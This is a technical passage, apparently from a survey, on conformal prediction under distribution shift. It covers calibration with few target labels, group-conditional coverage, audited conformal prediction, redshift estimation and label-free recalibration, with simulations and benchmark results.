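Wang and Qiao train a classifier on half of the source labels, then calibrate it separately for each class using the other half and the target labels. They weight each calibration case by the probability that it is the new case, given all the inputs in that class but not their order. Calculating this probability requires the ratio of the target density to the source density for inputs within the class, and a sum over every way of dividing the cases between source and target. An algebraic identity makes the sum feasible.

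If the developer knows the ratio, a weighted version of the rank argument can guarantee the intended coverage in every class, even if the ranking assumption is false. The ranking assumption affects the size of the sets. In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio from few target labels, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

In simulations with three classes and about 100 target labels per class, coverage averaged 90.3% with estimated weights, against a goal of 90%. Weighted source labels alone gave 81.1%, and target labels alone gave 88.5%. The 88.5% is surprising because ordinary conformal prediction should average at least 90% at any sample size. A likely reason is that the published formula places the new case's share at the highest possible confidence instead of the lowest, which makes the cut-off slightly too strict in small samples. The method may therefore improve on target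 labels alone more in the size of the prediction sets than in coverage.

### Stabilising the threshold with unlabelled target cases

Unlabelled target cases can also help to steady the threshold. Min and colleagues combine them with source labels in a method they call stable conformal prediction:

1. Use the source labels to learn how the score's distribution depends on the input.
2. Average the predicted distributions over the unlabelled target inputs, which gives an estimate of the score distribution in the target.
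3. Adjust the learned model to bring this estimate closer to the few observed target scores, with a penalty λ for moving away from the source model.
4. Take the threshold from the adjusted estimate.

When λ is zero, the method gives the ordinary conformal threshold. A very large λ means trusting the source model completely. The developer sets a tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and the method takes the largest λ that keeps the threshold between the target-score quantiles 2 points below and 2 points above the intended level. Average coverage then stays within about 2 points of the intended level, apart from a rounding term that shrinks as 1/(n + 1), even if the source model is poor.

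In a simulation with 30 target labels and 500 unlabelled cases, this rule reduced the standard deviation of the average interval length from 1.12 to 0.88, while the average length rose from 5.19 to 5.34. On a dataset of protein measurements, the standard deviation fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. Choosing the best λ with hindsight, which a developer could not do in practice, would have reduced it to 0.37. When the researchers took the threshold directly from the source model's estimate on a set of kidney images, coverage was 99.8% instead of 90% and the sets contained 7.6 classes instead of 4.3.

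Zhou and colleagues use no source labels. They first give each unlabelled target case an assumed score, computed as if the model's most likely answer were correct. These scores are too low because the model is sometimes wrong. To correct each one, they find the labelled case with the closest assumed score and add that case's true score minus its assumed score.

Suppose the model gives an unlabelled patient a 60% probability of pneumonia. If the score is 1 minus the probability, the patient's assumed score is 0.40. The closest labelled patient has an assumed score of 0.38 but turned out to have a less likely disease, with a true score of 0.87. Adding the difference of 0.49 to the unlabelled patient's assumed score gives 0.89.

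The method pools the estimated and true scores to set the threshold. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, coverage is at least

1 − α + [N/(N + n)] × [F(q) − F̃(q)],

where F(q) is the share of true scores at or below the threshold q and F̃(q) is the share of estimated ones. If 90% of the estimated scores fall below the threshold but only 84% of true scores would, coverage drops by nearly 6 points. Adding unlabelled cases reduces random variation but not this bias, because all the corrections come from the same few labels.

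On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, the researchers used 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images. The average distance between actual and intended coverage fell by 77%, and the prediction sets became 5.7% smaller. Twenty labels were evidently enough to describe the model's errors on this fairly easy task, but may not be on a harder one.

### Using related data only to shape the sets

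A more cautious approach is to let the related data decide which cases get wide intervals, and leave the overall level to the target labels. Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, do this with a small trusted sample and many unlabelled target inputs, which another model labels cheaply. They learn a threshold function q(x) by minimising

average trusted loss + λ × (average loss on the synthetic labels − average loss on the trusted inputs with synthetic labels).

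The loss is the pinball loss described earlier. The same model labels both sets of inputs, so the two averages in brackets have the same expected value. A systematic error in the synthetic labels therefore cancels on average.

The developer then uses a separate set of trusted labels to find one constant and adds it to q(x) for every input. The usual rank argument applies to this step, so average coverage is at least 1 − α however bad the synthetic labels are. If q(x) is too low by the same amount for every input, the constant corrects it exactly.

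Suppose a developer in the example with easy and hard cases has learned thresholds that are half what they should be, 0.82 for easy cases and 2.47 for hard ones. With a large trusted sample, the last step adds about 1.54 to each. The half-widths become 2.36 and 4.01, and coverage is 98% for easy cases and 82% for hard ones. Average coverage is 90%. The average half-width is 3.19, compared with 3.85 for a single threshold, so information about which cases are hard has shortened the intervals on average even though it was badly scaled.

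Across eight regression datasets, Chen and Li found that synthetic labels substantially improved conditional coverage and made the prediction sets smaller, while average coverage stayed valid. But the final constant still depends on a small trusted sample, so this approach does not make the overall level more stable.

Bayes-assisted conformal methods can use related data in a similar way, as a prior, which is a starting estimate that the target labels update. Relying on the Bayesian interval alone would be risky. Suppose the errors have an estimated standard deviation of 1 in the source data, and the developer gives this estimate the weight of 20 cases. The errors in ten target cases have a standard deviation of 2. The combined variance is (20 × 1 + 10 × 4)/30 = 2, and a 90% interval based on it covers only about 76% of target cases.

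A conformal method instead uses the Bayesian model only to score candidate answers. To avoid splitting a small sample, the developer can add the new case to the target data with each candidate answer in turn. Each time, the developer refits the model to all n + 1 cases and compares their scores. The refitted model treats the n + 1 cases alike, so the rank argument still applies and average coverage is valid for any prior fixed in advance. A poor prior makes the sets larger, and the repeated fitting can take a lot of computing.

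### What happens when the related data are bad

The methods respond very differently to misleading data:

| Method | What the related data determine | Result if they are badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | Nearly the whole threshold | Coverage can fall close to zero |
| Synthetic-powered inference | The threshold, between two target scores | Coverage can fall to a known minimum, such as 81% for a 90% goal with 15 labels |
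| Stable conformal prediction with a tolerance | The threshold, within the tolerance | Coverage changes by about the tolerance at most |
| Two-stage label-shift correction | Everything except the target's class shares | Probabilities stay wrong however many target labels there are |
| Posterior drift with estimated weights | The scores and most of the calibration sample | Coverage can fall, with no known minimum |
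| Estimated scores for unlabelled cases | Most of the calibration scores | Coverage falls by about the error in the estimated score distribution |
| Synthetic labels or a prior used only for scoring | Which cases get larger sets | Average coverage holds, but sets can be larger and conditional coverage worse |

A few target labels can't reliably show whether the related data are good enough. Suppose a developer checks how many of 15 target scores exceed a 90% threshold set on related data, and rejects the data if five or more do. Good data would fail this test only 1% of the time. But if the threshold missed 25% of target cases, the test would detect the problem only 31% of the time. A developer who needs 90% coverage and has no other reason to trust the related data should therefore use them only for scoring.

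## Finding and repairing the cases where the model fails

In the example with easy and hard cases, a half-width of 3.85 gives 90% coverage in the target population. It covers nearly all easy cases but only 80% of hard ones, so the risk of a miss in a hard case is twice the stated 10%.

Vovk illustrates the objection with a method that errs for 5% of people overall, but for 10% of men and no women, so the overall rate is inaccurate for both groups. Zhou and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised the answers for 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its prediction sets could reach 90% coverage without ever containing the correct answer for anyone in the other 10%.

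Choosing the smallest possible sets can make the problem worse. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with two independent standard normal variables, x and y. Since x carries no information about y, the sensible 90% interval for y is −1.64 to 1.64 for every x. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the points is a circle with a radius of about 2.15. If the developer reads the intervals off this circle, coverage still averages exactly 90%, but it is 97% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 2, and the interval is empty beyond x = 2.15.

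### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Ideally, coverage would be 90% at every input, whatever the population. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite sample if the inputs vary continuously.

The proof compares two populations that look the same in almost every sample. Suppose a developer has 1,000 house sales from one city and wants an interval for the price of a house with a particular floor area. Take a range of floor areas around it so narrow that only one house in a million falls inside. The 1,000 sales then have a 99.9% chance of including no such house. Suppose a second city is identical, except that prices of houses in this narrow range are spread evenly between zero and a trillion dollars.

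In the second city, an interval shorter than a billion dollars contains the price of such a house at most 0.1% of the time. To reach 90% coverage there, the method must give intervals longer than a billion dollars in about 90% of samples. But samples from the two cities are almost always alike, so the method must also give these intervals in the first city, where prices are normal. The same argument works with a narrower range and a wider spread of prices, so the intervals must be infinitely long.

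For classification, Vovk shows that each class must appear in the set with at least 90% probability. With ten classes, the average set would contain at least nine, which is no better than with the useless random score described earlier.

The result does not apply to an individual input with positive probability. In the example with easy and hard cases, the input has only two values, and the developer can collect labels for each. Assumptions about the data can also help. Vovk notes that useful sets with coverage at every input exist if the data follow a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman prove that their method approaches the ideal as the sample grows if the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. Neither result gives a developer with 200 labels and an unknown population a guarantee at every input.

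In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues look for weaker guarantees that would still reassure individuals. One candidate is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the target, without naming the groups in advance. A developer can achieve this by raising average coverage to 99%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 10% of its members. In our example, however, this would increase the half-width from 3.85 to about 7. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites this work as evidence that even relaxed guarantees are difficult to achieve.

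### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The problem is much easier if the developer can name the groups that matter. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists coverage within groups and within classes among the ways to partly avoid the impossibility result.

The simplest method is to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003 under the name Mondrian. The developer compares a new case's score only with the scores of calibration cases in the same group. Those cases are exchangeable with the new one, so the rank argument guarantees at least 90% coverage in every group. In our example, the thresholds approach 1.64 for easy cases and 4.93 for hard ones as the sample grows.

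The developer must define the groups without using the calibration labels, but can use anything learned from the training data. The developer can also set a different error rate for each group. Vovk's example is spam filtering, where mistaking a real email for spam usually does more harm than letting spam through. Groups can also be classes, as with label shift, but each class then needs enough labelled examples.

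Lei and Wasserman divide the range of inputs into small bins and require coverage in each. With one bin, this is ordinary average coverage. As the bins shrink, the guarantee approaches coverage at every input, but each bin contains fewer labels. If a hospital divides 200 labelled patients by sex, five age bands and four wards, it gets 40 groups with an average of five patients each. The threshold for 90% coverage is infinite in any group with fewer than nine patients.

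### Groups that overlap

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, avoid splitting the sample so finely. Their method can guarantee coverage for women, for patients over 65 and for patients on a given ward, without a separate threshold for every combination. It adds up one adjustment for each group that a case belongs to:

h(x) = β₀ + β₁G₁(x) + … + βₘGₘ(x),

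where Gⱼ(x) is 1 if x belongs to group j and 0 otherwise. If the basic threshold is 2, being over 65 adds 1 and having diabetes adds 1.5, then the threshold for a diabetic patient over 65 is 4.5. Ten overlapping groups need only 11 numbers, although they could form up to 1,024 combinations.

To decide whether a candidate answer belongs in the set, the developer adds the new case to the calibration sample as if that answer were true and chooses the β values that minimise the pinball loss over all n + 1 cases. The developer includes the answer if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold, and must repeat the fit for each candidate.

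A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose that m of the n + 1 cases belong to a group, and that a of these have scores above their thresholds. For each unit of a tiny increase in the group's β, the loss falls by 1 − α for each of the a cases and rises by α for each of the other m − a, a net change of α(m − a) − (1 − α)a = αm − a. If a were greater than αm, raising β would reduce the loss, so the best fit must leave at most a share α of the group above its thresholds. The fit treats all n + 1 cases alike, so a new case from the group is equally likely to be any of the m cases, and its set misses the true answer with probability at most α.

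The guarantee holds for each group but not for combinations of groups. Coverage could be 90% for women and 90% for patients over 65, but lower for women over 65.

A more general version replaces the groups with any chosen function g(x), as in the equation Joshi and colleagues use for reweighting. If g is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation reduces to coverage within that group.

### Audited conformal prediction

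After a change of population, the developer often doesn't know which groups to name. Fraudsters, for example, keep changing their tactics, so a fraud model may start to fail on a type of transaction that nobody has defined. Zhou and colleagues' audited conformal prediction uses target labels to find such cases. It trains a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the original model's answer is right.

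Let r(x) be the true probability that the original model's top answer is correct for a target case with input x. However many measurements x contains, r(x) is a single number, and it reflects noise in the answers, faults in the model and changes in the population. Zhou and colleagues aim for 90% coverage among cases with similar values of r(x). This is a weaker goal than coverage at every input, but it concentrates on the cases where the model fails. The method works as follows:

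1. Split the labelled target sample at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, record whether the original model's top answer is correct for each case.
3. Train the audit model to predict this from the input and from signals such as the original model's highest probability, or the gap between its two highest.
4. Use the audit model's estimates to form new prediction sets, and set their thresholds on the second half.

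Zhou and colleagues offer three versions of the last step. In the first, the original model's top answer takes the audit model's probability of being correct as its new probability, and the other answers share the rest. Suppose the original model gives a 95% probability of a tumour, but the audit model gives that answer a 60% chance of being correct. The new probabilities are 60% for a tumour and 40% for no tumour. The developer then applies ordinary split conformal prediction, which guarantees only average coverage.

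The second version keeps the original scores but sets two thresholds, one for cases that the audit model rates above a cut-off, such as 70%, and one for the rest. The third uses several cut-offs at once, which creates overlapping groups, and fits the threshold using the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès.

In the second and third versions, coverage is at least 1 − α in the groups that the audit model defines. For the groups that a perfect audit model would define, Zhou and colleagues prove for the third version that coverage is at least

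1 − α − (1 + α) × P(the audit model puts a case in the wrong group) / P(a case belongs to the true group).

Suppose the original model is unreliable for 20% of the target population, and the audit model puts 2% of all cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the goal is 90% coverage, the guaranteed coverage for the unreliable cases is 90% − 1.1 × 2%/20%, or 79%. For the reliable cases it is about 87%, because the same mistakes are a smaller share of a larger group. If unreliable cases made up only 2% of the target population, there would be no coverage guarantee for them.

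### A simulation with five classes

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 100 inputs and five classes. The original model learned from 10,000 source cases in which the first input determined the class. In the target, 10% of cases, identified by the value of the second input, had a class chosen at random, so no model could do better than guess.

The table gives averages over 50 runs with 2,000 target labels and a 90% coverage goal. Hard cases are those in which the original model has at most a 50% chance of being right. The coverage figures imply that hard cases made up about 18% of the target, probably because they also include some of the model's ordinary mistakes.

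| Method | Coverage, hard cases | Coverage, easy cases | Classes per set, hard cases | Classes per set, easy cases | Classes per set, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal with the original model | 46.5% | 99.4% | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 45.5% | 99.7% | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Split conformal with a retrained model | 69.7% | 94.5% | 2.71 | 2.16 | 2.26 |
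| Audit, new probabilities | 86.8% | 90.9% | 4.00 | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Audit, one cut-off | 91.7% | 92.4% | 4.60 | 1.28 | 1.90 |
| Audit, five cut-offs | 92.8% | 91.8% | 4.50 | 1.31 | 1.91 |

All six methods reached 90% coverage on average, but the first two missed the answer in more than half of the hard cases. Temperature scaling did not help because a single temperature cannot separate cases that the original model is equally confident about.

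When the class is random, sets must contain at least 4.5 of the five classes on average to reach 90% coverage, so sets of about that size are not wasteful. The audit methods gave large sets mainly to the cases that needed them, while retraining also made the sets larger for easy cases.

The audit methods compared less favourably with retraining when there were few labels. At 200 labels, they covered 56% to 74% of hard cases, while retraining covered 81%. But the retrained model's prediction sets contained an average of 3.8 of the five classes for both easy and hard cases, and the audit methods' sets averaged only 1.5 to 2.2.

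The details of the audit also affect coverage. In the first version, the developer must decide how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes when the top answer looks doubtful. Zhou and colleagues based the split on counts of which classes turned out to be true when the original model was wrong. When they instead kept the original model's relative probabilities for the other classes, coverage of hard cases with 2,000 labels fell from 87% to 61%.

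The audit became more valuable as the random cases became more common. When they made up 30% of the target, ordinary conformal prediction raised its single threshold so far that its sets contained 4.7 of the five classes on average. The audit with new probabilities produced sets that averaged 2.3 classes. Its sets averaged 4.2 classes for hard cases, with 87% coverage, and 1.2 classes for easy cases, with 92% coverage.

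### Tumour images from two hospitals

The second test used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, where the task is to classify whether a tumour is present. Hospitals differ in their patients, tissue staining and imaging equipment. Zhou and colleagues trained the original model on images from one hospital, then built a target population with 90% of its images from that hospital and 10% from another.

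Here nobody knows the true r(x). The researchers estimated it for each test image by finding the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled set of 5,000, and calculating the share that the original model had classified correctly. They defined the least reliable images as those with a share of a third or less. The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer for these images, and the average set size over all images, which can be at most 2:

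| Method | Coverage, least reliable images, 200 labels | Average set size, 200 labels | Coverage, least reliable images, 2,000 labels | Average set size, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal with the original model | 18% | 1.03 | 24% | 1.04 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 25% | 1.06 | 29% | 1.07 |
| Split conformal with a retrained model | 86% | 1.39 | 91% | 1.13 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 64% | 1.07 | 90% | 1.03 |
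| Audit, one cut-off | 41% | 1.05 | 86% | 1.05 |
| Audit, five cut-offs | 75% | 1.12 | 88% | 1.06 |

Average coverage was again close to 90% for every method. The other coverage figures imply that the least reliable images made up at most about 3% of the target, so even an 80% failure rate among them hardly affected the average.

Retraining gave the best coverage of these images at most sample sizes, but its sets were larger overall. One reason for the better coverage is that the test defines unreliable images by the original model's mistakes, which a new model won't necessarily repeat. Another is that the retrained model learned something about the second hospital. With 500 labels, it covered 89% of the least reliable images with an average set size of 1.36. The audit with five cut-offs covered 84% of them with an average set size of 1.82, so it usually listed both answers. The retrained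 model's sets were more informative to a doctor for those images, but less informative for the rest.

With two classes, an audit can also correct predictions. If the audit model gives the original answer a 10% chance of being right, the other answer has a 90% chance. This probably explains how, with 2,000 labels, the version with new probabilities covered 90% of the least reliable images using slightly smaller sets on average than the original model.

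Results on ordinary photographs in ten classes were closer to those of the simulation. A tenth of the target images had severely distorted contrast. With 2,000 labels, the audit with new probabilities covered 89% of the least reliable images, and its sets averaged 3.5 classes over all images. Retraining covered 81%, and its sets averaged 5.6 classes. With only 200 labels, the retrained model's sets averaged 9.1 of the ten classes.

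Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on the quality of the audit model. A good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, and splitting the sample leaves even fewer. In their experiments, the audit model also used measures such as an image's distance from the original training data. A developer without access to those data could not compute these measures, but the method can run without them.

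They also propose a way to choose between auditing and retraining. The developer trains both models on the first half of the labels, then uses a quarter of the second half to compare their coverage of apparently unreliable cases. The developer sets the final threshold using only the remaining labels, which number 75 if there are 200 target labels in total.

The retrained models in these experiments were at a considerable disadvantage because they learned from scratch on half of the target labels, without any of the source data. A developer who still has the source data could train on both together.

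### Adding target labels to the model's own data

A wider prediction set shows users that the model may be wrong, but it does not give them a better answer. If the model fails because its training data lacked a certain kind of case, a few examples of that kind may improve its predictions. The developer would then get smaller errors as well as a more accurate estimate of their size.

Measuring distances to galaxies is a good test case. Astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. A spectrum gives an accurate redshift but takes a long time to record. Newman and Gruen (2022), in *Photometric Redshifts for Next-Generation Surveys*, estimate that a large modern telescope would need nearly 16,000 years of observing to take good spectra of the 4 billion galaxies in one planned sample. Even then, 10% to 25% of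 the faint ones would not yield a secure redshift. Astronomers therefore train models to estimate redshifts from a galaxy's brightness in a few colours, using the redshifts of galaxies that do have spectra as labels.

Dey and Speagle tested whether a small representative sample could make up for the bias in these labels. They took a simulated catalogue and kept each galaxy with a probability that depended on its brightness and colour, following a real survey. They also removed galaxies whose redshifts were too high for that survey to measure. Fewer than 1% of the remaining galaxies had a redshift above 1.2, although the target population extended to 2.0. Because the selection depended on the redshift itself as well as on the inputs, this was not a pure covariate shift.

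Their best model on the biased data was LimiX-2, which its developers had pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes labelled examples as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training, so adding target labels means including the labelled target galaxies among those examples. The researchers call these galaxies a calibration sample, but the model uses them as training data.

They judged the predictions by a density loss. If p(z) is the probability density that the model gives to redshift z, the loss for one galaxy is

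∫ p(z)² dz − 2p(z_true),

and they averaged this over the test galaxies. Apart from a constant, the expected loss equals the average squared distance between the model's density and the true one. A lower value is therefore better, and the values here are all negative.

For example, suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over a band of width 0.1. The density is 10 inside the band, so the loss is 10 − 20 = −10 if the true redshift lies inside and +10 if it doesn't. If the bands contain 90% of true redshifts, the average loss is −8.

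Adding 1,000 representative galaxies helped a great deal when LimiX-2 had few biased ones, but very little when it had many:

| Biased galaxies | No representative galaxies | 1,000 representative galaxies | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −11.74 | −13.35 | 1.61 |
| 35,011 | −15.26 | −15.34 | 0.08 |

Additional biased data was also a good substitute for representative data. With 5,000 biased galaxies and no representative ones, the loss was −13.93, better than with 1,000 of each. If biased labels are cheap, a developer may improve this model more by spending money on extra biased labels than on representative ones.

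That conclusion may not hold for other models. FlexZBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, had a loss of −6.66 with all 35,011 galaxies in the biased sample. Adding 10,000 representative galaxies improved the loss to −8.29. Dey and Speagle suggest that decision trees extrapolate poorly to kinds of galaxies missing from the biased sample.

They also tried reweighting the biased galaxies, which changed the loss by less than 10%, and describe the gain as negligible. But that limit is fairly loose, since 10% of a loss of −15.26 is about 1.5, far more than the 0.08 gained from adding representative galaxies. We still expect reweighting to do little here, because it cannot replace galaxies that the selection removed.

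A better density loss does not guarantee coverage. In the example above, bands of width 0.1 that contain 90% of true redshifts have an average loss of −8, and so do bands half as wide that contain only 70%. The study reports no coverage figures for the models' intervals, so it does not show whether 1,000 representative galaxies among 35,011 biased ones were enough to correct overconfidence. It also did not test keeping the 1,000 galaxies out of the model and using them to recalibrate its predictions instead.

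### Dividing the labels between repair and calibration

A developer who updates a model with target labels cannot use the same labels to set its error margin, because the model's errors on them tend to be smaller than on new cases. Suppose a developer fits a linear regression with 20 coefficients to 100 labels with normal errors. The typical error on those labels will be about 20% smaller than on new cases, so a margin that covers 90% of the fitted cases will cover only about 81% of new ones. The difference between the two errors can be much larger for more flexible models. A model like LimiX-2 may simply copy a galaxy's true redshift if that value is among its examples, and the apparent error would then be close to zero.

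Astronomers have long distinguished these two uses of labels. Newman, Abate and colleagues (2013), in *Spectroscopic Needs for Imaging Dark Energy Experiments*, separate training, which makes each galaxy's redshift estimate more precise, from calibration, by which they mean learning the true distribution of redshifts in a group of galaxies. Extra training labels eventually stop helping because noise in the images limits how precise any estimate can be, but extra calibration labels continue to reduce the uncertainty in a group's average redshift.

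In their view, one large representative sample could serve both purposes. For a coverage guarantee, the developer would still have to split it at random, using one part to update the model or train an audit model and the other to set the threshold. Comparing several repairs would require a third part, because choosing the repair that looks best on the calibration labels would make its errors look smaller than they are.

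The best way to divide the labels depends on why the model fails. In the five-class simulation, the hardest cases had random answers, so using labels for retraining could not make those cases predictable. The labels were more useful for finding the cases and widening their prediction sets. The images from the second hospital differed in ways that a model could learn, and retraining improved the answers for them.

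The amount of source data also matters. For LimiX-2 with 35,011 biased galaxies, adding all 1,000 representative ones reduced the loss by only 0.08, so a developer would give up little by keeping them all for calibration. With 1,000 biased galaxies, the improvement was 20 times as large. In that case, the developer might give the model 800 representative galaxies and keep 200 to set the threshold. Coverage would still average at least 90%, but it would vary more from one calibration sample to the next than with 1,000 labels.

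Cross-validation can make fuller use of a small sample. The developer divides the target labels into, say, ten parts, updates the model ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and scores each case with the model that was not updated on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this kind of approach for auditing with fewer labels. The general guarantee is weaker, at only about 80% coverage for a 90% goal, but actual coverage is usually closer to 90%.

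With a simple split, the coverage guarantee applies only to the model that the developer calibrated. Adding the 200 held-out galaxies to the training data after setting the threshold would probably improve the predictions slightly, but the guarantee would not apply to the retrained model.

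## Whether target labels can be avoided

Every repair in the previous section uses target labels, and sometimes a developer has none. A self-driving car has to act before anyone can label what its camera has just recorded. A hospital with a new scanner would first need specialists to read its images, and conditions might change again before the specialists finished.

Unlabelled target inputs are easy to collect and up to date, and a model is usually less confident on unfamiliar ones. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several image collections and found that the model gave the true class a lower probability on those where it was less certain on average. A drop in confidence can therefore suggest how much larger the prediction sets should be.

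Even a rough correction may be much better than none. In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated prediction sets to contain the correct label for 90% of ordinary photographs. Without correction, the sets contained the correct label for only 38% or 64% of sketches of the same kinds of object, depending on the score used to build the sets.

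### Enlarging the sets when the model is unsure

Kasa and colleagues start from a cut-off set on source labels, so that a class enters the prediction set if its probability is at least τ. They then measure the model's uncertainty on each unlabelled target case by its entropy,

h(x) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K classes are equally likely. For 90% coverage, the developer finds the value u that 90% of the target entropies do not exceed, and divides the cut-off by u if u is above 1.

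Suppose a model that distinguishes 20 diseases has a source cut-off of 40%, and u is 2. Dividing by u lowers the cut-off to 20%, and a version that divides by u² lowers it to 10%. Kasa and colleagues used target labels afterwards to find the best power of u, which was between 1 and 2 for mild and moderate shifts and higher for severe ones. A developer without labels would not know which power to choose. With only two classes, entropy never exceeds 0.69, so the cut-off stays the same however badly the model performs.

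A further version also updates the model on the unlabelled inputs to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The table shows coverage and average set size for a 90% goal, using u²:

| Target data | Source cut-off | Entropy scaling | Entropy scaling and updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like the source | 81%, 2.5 classes | 91%, 7.6 classes | 91%, 8.7 classes |
| Satellite images | 87%, 6.2 classes | 96%, 15.3 classes | 94%, 16.4 classes |
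| Artistic renditions | 50%, 3.4 classes | 72%, 23.3 classes | 80%, 16.1 classes |
| Photographs chosen because models misclassify them | 3%, 3.4 classes | 27%, 15.1 classes | 30%, 10.1 classes |

The method fully corrected the first shift and overcorrected the second. In the last row, 70% of the sets still did not contain the correct answer.

The label-free method's most favourable result came from images whose corruption gradually worsened. The version with an updated model averaged 88% coverage with 22 classes per set. Four methods that received the true label after every prediction averaged 90%, but with more than 100 classes per set. The labels made coverage steadier. In the worst stretch of 128 images, coverage was off by 20 percentage points for the label-free method and by 5 to 7 points for those four methods.

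### Calibrating the source at a stricter level

Yilmaz and Heckel look for a stricter coverage level that, when applied to the source, gives the intended coverage in the target. They compare the distributions of the model's highest probability in the two populations.

For 90% target coverage, the developer finds the confidence level that 10% of target cases fall below. Suppose this is 35%, and only 4% of source cases fall below it. The developer then calibrates on source labels for 96% coverage instead of 90%. The developer also estimates a second coverage level from a similar comparison among the most confident cases, and uses the stricter of the two.

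In their charts, this closes most of the gap in coverage on several shifted image collections, and nearly all of it on some. They also prove that the first estimate gives the right coverage in large samples for a simple two-class problem where one feature always indicates the class and a second feature's link to the class changes. The result doesn't extend to shifts in general. In a test on infographics, a classifier gave very high confidence to almost every image, and the second estimate brought no improvement.

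*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers a change of sensor. The developer has labelled images from the old sensor and unlabelled pairs of images showing the same scene through both sensors. The method uses the pairs to learn to convert old-sensor images into new-sensor ones, then calibrates on the converted images with their original labels. Because the conversion is imperfect, the method also compares the model's confidence on converted and real target images.

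The safety margin δ is the largest gap between the two distributions of confidence, plus an allowance for sampling error. The developer calibrates at an error rate of α − δ instead of α. With 1,000 images of each kind and 95% certainty, the allowance alone is 9.4 percentage points, so a developer who wants 90% coverage must calibrate for at least 99.4%. With 10,000 of each, the allowance is 3 points.

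This guarantees coverage only if the gap in the true answers' scores is no larger than the gap in confidence, apart from an error ε that lowers the guaranteed level. Estimating ε requires target labels. If the new sensor makes the model wrong more often without making it less confident, δ will be too small.

### Treating the model's answers as labels

A developer can also calibrate on target inputs as if the model's top answers were correct. These pseudo-labels make the model look too accurate, so the sets are too small. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, bound the loss of coverage. They assume that class shares stay the same and that the inputs within each class move only a limited distance. Coverage is then at least

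1 − α − L_source − Mρ.

L_source is the model's average loss on source cases. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a right answer with a narrow lead has a loss of up to 1. M limits how fast that lead can change as the input changes, and ρ is the average distance inputs have moved. If the source loss is 0.15 and Mρ is 0.10, a developer aiming for 80% coverage is guaranteed only 55%.

Adding a safety margin τ to the threshold raises the guarantee to

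1 − α − min{L_target, H_target/(1 + τ/2)},

where L_target is the same loss in the target and H_target is a stricter loss that grows with the size of the model's mistakes. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the guarantee for an 80% goal is 50% with no margin and 70% with a margin of 10. The developer can't calculate either loss without target labels, and Siahkali and colleagues used such labels to choose the margin in their experiment.

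They also propose a method that keeps pseudo-labels where the model is confident and uses random labels elsewhere. The random labels raise the threshold. Source labels determine how confident the model must be for a pseudo-label to be kept. The table compares this method with entropy scaling on noisy images, for an 80% goal. An average set size below one class means that some sets were empty.

| Target data | Source labels | Pseudo-labels and random labels | Entropy scaling | Target labels |
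|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild noise | 72%, 0.7 classes | 90%, 1.0 | 99%, 2.0 | 80%, 0.8 |
| Digits, severe noise | 24%, 0.4 classes | 53%, 2.3 | 62%, 3.1 | 80%, 5.5 |
| Ten kinds of object, severe noise | 30%, 0.8 classes | 78%, 4.8 | 39%, 1.2 | 80%, 5.1 |
| 100 kinds of object, severe noise | 56%, 5.0 classes | 86%, 24.6 | 84%, 20.5 | 80%, 17.1 |

Two label-free methods improved on source calibration in every row, but entropy scaling's coverage ranged from 39% to 99%. A third always exceeded 80% coverage, but its prediction sets contained more than eight of the ten digits on average.

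### Correcting probabilities without target labels

TransCal and LaSCal choose a temperature for the target using source labels and unlabelled target inputs. TransCal, from 2020, assumes covariate shift. It weights source cases by the likelihood ratio when estimating calibration error, and reduces the noise from large weights. LaSCal, from 2024, assumes label shift. It weights source cases by class, and estimates the weights from unlabelled target inputs. Each method has the limits of its weighting.

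In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) instead train a second model to recognise topics on which a language model is overconfident. The second model reads 20 unlabelled questions on a topic and predicts, for each of ten confidence levels, what share of the language model's answers above that level will be correct. The developer can use these predictions to correct the language model's stated probabilities or to decide when it should decline to answer.

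To train it, the researchers built 20,000 mixtures of labelled questions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology, and calculated the true curve for each. The training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. They tested the method on two 2023 language models, PaLM 2 and LLaMA, using new mixtures of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

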